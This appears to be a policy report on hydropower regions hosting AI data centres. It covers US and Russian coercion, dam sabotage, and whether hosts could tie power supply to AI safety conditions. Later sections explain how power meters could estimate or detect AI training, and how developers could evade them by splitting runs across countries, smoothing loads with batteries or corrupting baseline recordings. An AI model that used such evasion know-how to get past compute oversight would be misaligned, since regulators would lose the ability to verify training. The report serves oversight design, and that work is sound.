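The United States has coerced Canada since 2025 by almost any definition. In January 2025, Donald Trump spoke of using "economic force" to make Canada part of the United States. In March, his administration imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on many Canadian goods and 10 per cent on energy, citing migration and drug smuggling. A tariff makes Canadian power more expensive for American buyers, so a government that mainly wanted more of it would be unlikely to impose one.

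Ontario, which gets more of its power from nuclear plants than from dams, tried to use its electricity exports to pressure the United States. On 10 March 2025 it imposed a 25 per cent surcharge on exports to Michigan, Minnesota and New York. But the United States could do more damage to Canada than Canada could do to it, and Ontario suspended the surcharge the next day, after Trump threatened to double the planned tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium.

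The threat to withhold power arose again in 2026 as trade talks faltered and new tariffs loomed. The Atlantic Council's *Canada wants a deal, but Washington keeps moving the goalposts* (2026) describes the breakdown in talks. Walton (2026), in *US-Canada trade war threatens electricity imports, prices*, reports that New England's grid operator thinks losing Canadian power would mostly cost the region money, at least in normal weather. In a severe cold spell, the region could run short of power. However, Quebec would also have little power to spare then, so it would give up less by cutting exports.

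Canada's dispute with the United States over a digital services tax is more relevant to data centres. Canada planned to tax the revenue of large technology companies, most of them American. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over this, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The United States could make a similar threat over Quebec's proposed data-centre rate or a Norwegian licensing law. Such a threat seems much more likely than a demand for the dams, because American companies would benefit directly and the host could give in by changing a regulation.

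The dispute over the Columbia River is directly about electricity. Under a treaty in force since 1964, dams in British Columbia hold back water to reduce flooding in American towns and help American power stations downstream generate more electricity. In return, the United States owes Canada half of the extra power. A 2024 draft agreement would have cut that share by 37 per cent immediately and by 50 per cent by 2033. The Trump administration paused the talks in March 2025. The pause by itself was ordinary bargaining, but Trump was also threatening Canada over many other issues at the time. In this dispute, the United States wants to send less power north, not to take control of Canada's dams.

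Canada and the United States revived their trade talks in November 2026. No deal was final, and claims about tariffs and the Keystone oil pipeline remained unconfirmed, according to *Canada and U.S. revive trade talks but key terms remain unsettled* (Murray, 2026).

Trump's claims on Greenland also involved coercion. In January 2025 he refused to rule out military force, and a year later he threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed an American takeover, including Denmark and Norway. He withdrew the threat days later, after announcing the outline of a deal with the head of NATO. Trump's main reason was military security, and American officials also mentioned minerals. Greenland has rivers that engineers could dam, but its five hydropower plants have a combined capacity of only about 90 MW.

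The Greenland dispute weakens the common reassurance that NATO membership protects hydropower regions from coercion. Norway, Iceland, Canada and Denmark all belong to NATO, which makes attacking their power plants very risky for Russia. But the alliance gives them much less protection from the United States, its strongest member. The United States also has the most leverage over AI hosts, because it can withhold both chips and military support.

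### A captured power station that produces nothing

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022, early in the invasion of Ukraine. With six reactors and about 5,700 MW of capacity, it was the largest nuclear plant in Europe and had provided around a fifth of Ukraine's electricity before the war. The seizure is the clearest recent example of one state taking another's generating capacity by force, though it did not involve hydropower.

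In May 2022, about two months after Russia seized the plant, Deputy Prime Minister Marat Khusnullin said that if Ukraine would not pay for the plant's electricity, "the plant will work for Russia" (The Moscow Times, 2022). Because he spoke after the seizure, his remark doesn't prove that Russia attacked the plant for its electricity. The site also had military value, and taking it deprived Ukraine of power whether or not Russia could use any.

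Russia planned to connect the plant to its own grid and to Crimea by September, but damaged power lines and an explosion at a Crimean substation contributed to the plan's failure, according to the Kennan Institute. Ukraine's grid operator called supplying Russia from the plant "physically impossible", according to Bellona (2022), a Norwegian environmental organisation. Russian engineers also could not run the plant without its Ukrainian staff, whom Russia kept working under pressure that included torture.

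Russia kept trying to restart the occupied Ukrainian nuclear plant. The Moscow Times' *Russia Building Power Lines to Restart Occupied Ukrainian Nuclear Plant* (2025) reports that Russia was building new lines towards the plant, and that Vladimir Putin had reportedly promised the head of the UN's nuclear watchdog that it would "definitely" restart. By October 2025, Russia still had to restore the water supply, load new fuel and expand the lines, according to Bellona's *Moscow plans to wire seized Ukrainian nuclear plant to its own grid* (2025).

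Computing has entered the negotiations over the plant. In December 2025, Putin said the United States was interested in using the plant's electricity to mine cryptocurrency, the Kyiv Post reported. Putin had a reason to present the plant as something Russia and the United States could share, but President Zelensky confirmed an American proposal for the United States, Ukraine and Russia to manage it together, with the Americans in the lead.

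More than four years after the seizure, the plant still generates no power and needs electricity from outside to keep its fuel cool. In November 2026 it lost both its external power lines for the 28th time since the war began, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026).

A hydropower station would be easier to restart than a nuclear plant, since it needs no nuclear fuel and fewer specialists, but its transmission lines would be just as exposed. An occupier would have a lot to guard, because Norway's reservoirs are spread over hundreds of valleys and the lines from Quebec's northern dams run about 1,000 kilometres to Montreal.

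### When pressure might still pay

In purely financial terms, coercion makes sense only if:

*chance of success × (money saved + value of getting power earlier) > cost of the pressure*

Suppose that pressure has a 30 per cent chance of success, slightly below the success rate in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. Hydropower at Quebec's present price would save US$160 million a year compared with gas, or US$1.6 billion over ten years. If an owner sells computing for 30 per cent above cost, as assumed earlier, starting a 1,000 MW site one month sooner would be worth about US$180 million. In the two rows with a race, the government values each month gained at ten times that amount.

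| Situation | Time gained over gas | Value if pressure works | Value at a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small turbines are available | None | US$1.6bn | US$0.5bn |
| Turbine shortage | 3 years | US$8.1bn | US$2.4bn |
| Turbine shortage and a short race | 3 years | US$66bn | US$20bn |
| Short race, but the host must first build new lines | None | US$1.6bn | US$0.5bn |

Even a mild dispute can cost more than the smaller amounts in the last column. The United States and Canada traded about US$760 billion of goods in 2024. If a dispute stopped 1 per cent of that trade, and each lost dollar of trade left Americans ten cents poorer, the dispute would cost them US$760 million in a year. Military occupation costs far more. The war in Iraq cost the United States more than US$100 billion a year at its peak, five times the largest value in the last column.

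Equipment shortages strengthen the motive for coercion because they delay the alternatives to hydropower, turning a small saving into a large gain in time. Large gas turbines already have long delivery times. China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries, so a trade war could delay both. However, a transformer shortage would also delay the host's new power lines, reducing what pressure could achieve.

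A short AI race would make coercion look much more attractive, but only if the power came quickly. New transmission lines in Norway can take ten years or more. A coerced host could supply 1,000 MW within months only by diverting it from smelters, other industry or exports to a site that already had high-capacity lines. For the United States, the easiest such power to get is the 10.4 TWh a year that Hydro-Québec already sells to New York. That would run a 1,000 MW site all year, and American buyers can bid for it without coercion.

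Paying more is usually a better choice than threatening the host. Doubling Quebec's present rate would cost the buyer an extra US$4.3 billion over ten years. If the host accepted this offer, the buyer would still be US$3.8 billion better off in the turbine shortage. A threat would be worth US$2.4 billion on average, before subtracting its costs.

No company can pay to bypass Norway's pause on grid reservations, and a moratorium in Quebec would have the same effect. Such rules protect local users, but they leave a foreign government that wants power quickly with fewer peaceful ways to get it. A host could reduce the risk of coercion by keeping a lawful route open for exceptional projects, such as an auction like British Columbia's or a special contract that includes new power plants.

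### Sabotage and the law of war

A state might also damage a hydropower system to punish the host or slow a rival's AI work. On 7 April 2025, hackers took control of a small dam at Bremanger in western Norway, probably through a weak password, and opened a valve. The dam supplied a fish farm, not a power station. For about four hours it released roughly 500 litres a second above the normal flow, but nobody was hurt because the river could carry far more. In August, the head of Norway's security service blamed Russia and said such attacks were meant to spread fear.

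Someone who wanted to stop a data centre could attack its power lines more easily than the data centre itself. In December 2014, a pilot sabotaged two Hydro-Québec lines from a small plane and cut power to more than 180,000 customers. A similar attack would leave a data centre's chips idle until the lines were working again.

Article 56 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations if the damage could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. A nuclear plant can lose this protection if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. A dam loses it only if the dam is also being used for something other than its normal function. Generating power for a military AI system arguably wouldn't meet that condition.

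The protocol doesn't protect the data centre itself or cover peacetime hacking. Canada, Norway, Iceland and Russia are parties to it, but the United States never ratified it. Ukraine's Kakhovka dam was destroyed in June 2023 while Russian forces controlled it. The breach flooded dozens of towns and villages and drained the reservoir that supplied cooling water to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

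## Could hosts use electricity supply to set safety conditions on AI?

A government that can refuse a data centre electricity can also attach conditions to supplying it. It could require AI developers to report large training runs, let outsiders test their models, report serious incidents, or accept limits on their electricity use in an emergency. Quebec already makes large grid connections depend on commitments about jobs and energy use, but hydropower regions don't appear to have set similar conditions for AI safety. Light reporting duties look feasible, but these regions probably host too little frontier compute to impose stricter conditions.

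### Conditions that hosts attach to power today

Anyone who wants 5 MW or more of power in Quebec must fill in Hydro-Québec's 18-page form, *Development project of 5 MW or more* (2025). The answers become binding conditions if the applicant gets the power. Data-centre companies must state whether the site is for AI, where its data will come from and whether they could move the processing elsewhere. All applicants must name their likely customers and state how much power they could give up at peak times. The form has no questions about training runs, safety tests or AI incidents.

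Quebec could add such questions fairly easily, but a court might not uphold the resulting conditions. A minister could count AI safety among the social effects that officials may consider, though the October ruling against the rate decrees suggests that judges might reject such a broad reading.

Norway's grid and data-centre rules don't appear to set safety conditions on AI, though the licensing system that Norwegian political parties want to study could. In Iceland, Landsvirkjun's contracts are private, so outsiders can't check them for safety clauses.

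Britain, which has little hydropower, has partly linked electricity supply to the public interest. In HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), the government promises to help "strategic" data centres that pass five tests, on energy bills, local communities, the environment, jobs and security. The help includes faster grid connections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), and the security test includes sharing relevant information with the government. Neither account mentions rules on how companies train or test their models.

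### What each condition would involve

| Condition | Who has the information | What the power supplier could check |
|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs | The AI developer | Whether the site used enough energy for such a run |
| Allow outside testing | The developer and the testers | Nothing |
| Report serious incidents | The developer and its customers | Almost nothing |
| Accept a power limit in an emergency | The power supplier | Whether the site stayed below the limit |

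For the first three, electricity would give the host only leverage, and the host would need other ways to check whether the developer had complied. The operator usually holds the power contract, so the operator would have to write the condition into its agreements with customers. At Narvik, for example, a duty placed on Nscale would reach OpenAI only through Microsoft.

A power limit is the only safety condition that the electricity supplier could enforce itself. Quebec already has much of what it would need, because applicants for power can agree to interruptions of up to 100 hours each winter. Hydro-Québec could add an AI emergency to the permitted reasons for an interruption. The host would also have to apply the limit to backup generators, or the site could keep running on diesel.

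Cutting the power would pause a training run but might do little to stop a finished model. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a copy of a model can run on far fewer chips than it took to train, and that regulators would struggle to find every copy. If a dangerous model were running in both Quebec and Texas, a power cut in Quebec would stop only the copies there.

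Cutting off a large site suddenly could also harm the grid. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 line fault in Virginia that led to a 1,500 MW drop in data-centre demand within 82 seconds, and warn that such drops can make a grid unstable. A host would therefore want to reduce a very large site's power in stages, particularly in Iceland, where average demand for all uses is only about 2,300 MW.

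### From metered power to computation

An electricity meter can give a rough upper limit on how much computing a site has done:

*most computation possible = energy used × share that reaches the servers × operations per unit of energy*

An operation here is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A 100 MW site running at full power for 90 days uses 216,000 MWh. Vercellino and colleagues note that computing equipment can account for up to 90 per cent of a site's power, so the servers could use up to about 194,000 MWh.

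We have to guess which chips the site would use, so we assume Nvidia's H100, first sold in 2022. A server with eight H100s has a rated power of 10.2 kW, but it peaked at 8.4 kW in measurements that Vercellino and colleagues cite. That peak is 1.05 kW per chip, so the site could run about 86,000 chips. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the site could perform at most about 6.7 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days.

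Real training runs achieve less, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The first row of the table assumes 40 per cent of the rated speed. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) gives a utilisation of nearly 80 per cent for training, but that probably measures how busy the chips are, and a busy chip can still run much slower than its rated speed. The third row uses the estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year.

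| Assumption about the 100 MW site | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|
| H100 chips at 40% of rated speed | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| H100 chips at full rated speed | 6.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Chips four years newer, at full rated speed | 4.4 × 10²⁷ |
| The same newer chips, using less precise numbers to double their speed | 8.7 × 10²⁷ |

The same meter reading could therefore come from amounts of computing that differ by a factor of more than 30. The host could narrow the range by requiring the operator to declare its chips. Even then, total energy limits how much computation could have taken place "only weakly" if the operator is trying to mislead, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026).

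The limit is most useful for ruling out large training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists proposed international agreements that would ban training runs above thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A site that averaged 5 MW for 90 days couldn't have completed a run of 10²⁷ operations on its own, even on the table's most generous assumptions, provided it had no power source behind the meter. A site that averaged 100 MW over the same period might have completed one, or might only have run existing models to answer customers' questions.

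Quebec's 5 MW threshold would work fairly well for a reporting rule. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 5 MW site running H100s at 40 per cent of their rated speed would reach that total in about 67 days. With chips four years newer, it would take about 10 days, so some smaller sites could also train such a model.

Researchers outside government usually can't make this calculation. In AlphaGalileo's *Data centres' insatiable demand for electricity will change the entire energy sector*, the AI researcher Sébastien Gros complains that power suppliers don't disclose how much electricity data centres use. A government that owns the supplier could get the figures, if the law lets it use billing data for this purpose.

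### What the meter cannot show

Even exact power readings don't identify a model, because two developers could train different models on the same chips and use nearly the same amount of electricity. Sastry and colleagues similarly note that satellite images can reveal a data centre but not which models it holds. A regulator needs records from the operator or the developer to learn which models are there.

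Hosts can partly distinguish AI training from other work by its electricity use. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* reports that training looks like a steady industrial load in hourly data, while demand from people using models varies. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a steady 10 MW load could equally be a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. This is less of a problem for the host, which knows from the customer's application that the site is a data centre. But a data centre serving users around the world might also have fairly steady demand, and so look like training.

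A faster meter would help detect AI training. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, but they had no measurements from a real large site. Because the method detects the rhythm in power use rather than training itself, other programs with a regular cycle can also set it off. Operators can hide some training from such a meter, though doing so usually has considerable drawbacks.

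Grid companies may unintentionally make it harder for a safety regulator to monitor AI training through its power use. One remedy for the rapid power changes behind Statnett's pause is to install batteries that smooth them out, but the batteries would also smooth out the rhythm of training before it reached the grid meter. The regulator would then need a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

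Checks closer to the chips are more accurate, but the utility can't do them alone. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to one chip's power cable and compared its readings with earlier recordings of permitted work. The system caught all 188 periods of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 86,000 chips would produce nearly 10,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to monitor a small sample or make the test much less sensitive. They would also need to record the permitted work under supervision, because Kimpson found that incomplete or corrupted recordings could make the system miss training.

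A sensor at one site cannot measure the parts of a training run that take place elsewhere. If a developer split a run of 10²⁶ operations equally among five countries, each would host only 2 × 10²⁵. A country that required reports above 5 × 10²⁵ would receive no report unless its rule covered the developer's whole run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that spreading training over many smaller clusters also makes undeclared sites harder for inspectors to find.

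### Why chips are easier to regulate than electricity

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for regulating AI through computing power. Large clusters are hard to hide, owners can deny people access to them, regulators can count the chips and measure their speed, and a few companies control the supply of advanced chips. Data and algorithms are harder to control because people can copy them. Governments could use computing power to learn who is developing advanced AI, to steer chips towards beneficial work, and to enforce safety rules.

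As a means of regulating AI, electricity shares three advantages with advanced chips to some extent. A 100 MW connection is hard to hide, the supplier can switch it off, and a meter measures how much electricity it delivers. The main weakness of a safety policy based on hydropower is that many countries can generate electricity. A developer that dislikes Quebec's terms can burn gas in Texas, but it can't easily find another maker of the most advanced chips.

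Later proposals also give electricity a supporting role. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) suggests usage reports from data centres, advance approval of risky training and an international agency to oversee national rules, with access to advanced chips as the reward for joining. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for a group concerned with existential risk, compared eight sets of proposals and found power monitoring in five. They think monitoring works best alongside satellite images, but it needs the utility's cooperation. Hosts with public power companies could provide this, and the companies' records would be useful even if the hosts never threatened to cut off supply.

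Sastry and colleagues also warn that regulating computing could expose private data and trade secrets and concentrate too much power. They recommend exempting small users. A host could ask only about computing runs above a high threshold and keep the answers confidential.

### How much computing the hosts would need

A developer will accept a condition if complying is less burdensome than leaving. A reporting duty would add little expense. If ten people prepared the reports at a total cost of C$3 million a year, the yearly cost of a 100 MW site would rise by about 0.3 per cent. Delay and the loss of secrecy are bigger concerns for developers.

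The time lost by leaving depends on how much of its computing the developer has in the host regions. Suppose that its computing doubles every year. If it gave up half, it would need a year to get back to where it was. For smaller shares, the setback is:

*setback = 1 year × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − share given up))*

The table also shows how much power the hosts would need to run the same share of all AI chips. It uses a worldwide total of 20.2 million chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI, and assumes that each chip needs as much power as an H100.

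| Share of computing in the host regions | Setback from leaving | Power needed for that share of the world's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 days | 240 MW |
| 5% | 27 days | 1,200 MW |
| 10% | 8 weeks | 2,400 MW |
| 30% | 6 months | 7,100 MW |

If outside testing delayed a developer by a month, the hosts would need to house a little over 5 per cent of its computing for leaving to delay it more than the testing would. To enforce a six-month pause, they would need about 30 per cent. Norway, Quebec and Iceland account for little more than 1 per cent of the world's data-centre electricity, and probably less of its frontier compute. They could therefore ask a typical developer to accept a delay of only a few days. A developer with an unusually large site in one of them would have more to lose by leaving, at least until it built elsewhere.

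The hosts' share is also hard to raise. To host 10 per cent of today's chips, the three regions would need more than twice the power that all their data centres now use or can draw. By the time companies had built that capacity, the world would have many more chips. Britain's government wants 6,000 MW of AI data centres by 2030, so a coalition would gain more from adding Britain than from adding several small hydropower regions.

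### Diversion and joint action

If Quebec acted alone, the likely result would depend on which condition it set. Few developers would give up a scarce grid connection to avoid a short confidential report. Mandatory testing before each large run would probably send some new frontier projects to places that don't require it, such as Alberta or Texas. A broad right to cut power in an emergency could have the same effect, because lenders would worry about their loans. Hosts haven't tried these conditions, so there is no direct evidence on the size of these effects.

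Losing a project over a safety condition would cost Quebec or Norway little money, because other customers want the power. The loss would matter more for safety, since the developer could do the same training elsewhere without the condition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes a related argument about the EU's AI Act, that a strict rule in one market won't necessarily spread because companies may be able to comply only there.

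Acting together would stop developers from playing hydropower regions off against each other. But each member would be tempted to drop the condition and take the projects that the others turned away. The temptation would be strongest where power lacks buyers, as in northern Iceland, and weakest where buyers are already waiting. The members would also need a legal form that suited them all. Norway could sign a treaty. Quebec could pass matching rules, but it would probably need Canada's federal government to make a binding agreement with other states.

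Hosts could reduce diversion by offering a reward, as Britain's covenant does. A hydropower region could give faster connections to operators whose customers report large runs and accept outside testing. Starting a 100 MW site one month sooner could, by the earlier estimate, be worth C$25 million, far more than the reports would cost. Norway would have to change its queue rules first.

Retaliation by the United States is a serious risk because most of the affected companies would be American. It could respond as it did to Canada's digital services tax, or restrict chip deliveries. Several hosts acting together would be harder to punish, but the United States could offer one of them a better deal to leave the group. Hosts would take less risk by asking only for information that developers already give another regulator. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the largest models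 on its market to test them and report serious incidents.

Hosts might also seek a place in a wider agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, whose governing council could admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". A region with 1 per cent of the world's computing would have a weak claim to a seat, much weaker than that of the Netherlands, home to the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

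### Expertise and the temptation of revenue

Hydro-Québec knows how to run dams, but it has no particular ability to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. A host that wrote its own tests might demand the wrong ones or accept a developer's assurances too easily. It could instead rely on evaluators in other countries, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The developer would provide a certificate showing that a recognised evaluator had tested the model, and the host would only have to check that the certificate was genuine and up to date.

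Relying on an outside evaluator is a good way for a host to make up for its lack of expertise, but it makes the host dependent on others. The evaluator would need enough staff and the developer's cooperation. The evaluator's government might also pressure it, especially if the developer was an important national company. Recognising evaluators from several countries would reduce that risk.

The governments that would enforce a safety condition also earn money from the sites, Quebec through Hydro-Québec and Norway through its loan to the Narvik project. Foreign evaluators can't solve that problem. At Quebec's proposed rate, shutting down a 100 MW site for a week would cost Hydro-Québec only about C$2 million in sales, but ministers might worry more about deterring future investors. They would find it easier to act if the law named an independent body that could order a power limit and specified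 in advance what evidence that body needed.

In Quebec, even the choice of evaluator could be political. Canada's AI safety institute belongs to the federal government, and a Parti Québécois government might prefer to rely on British or French evaluators.
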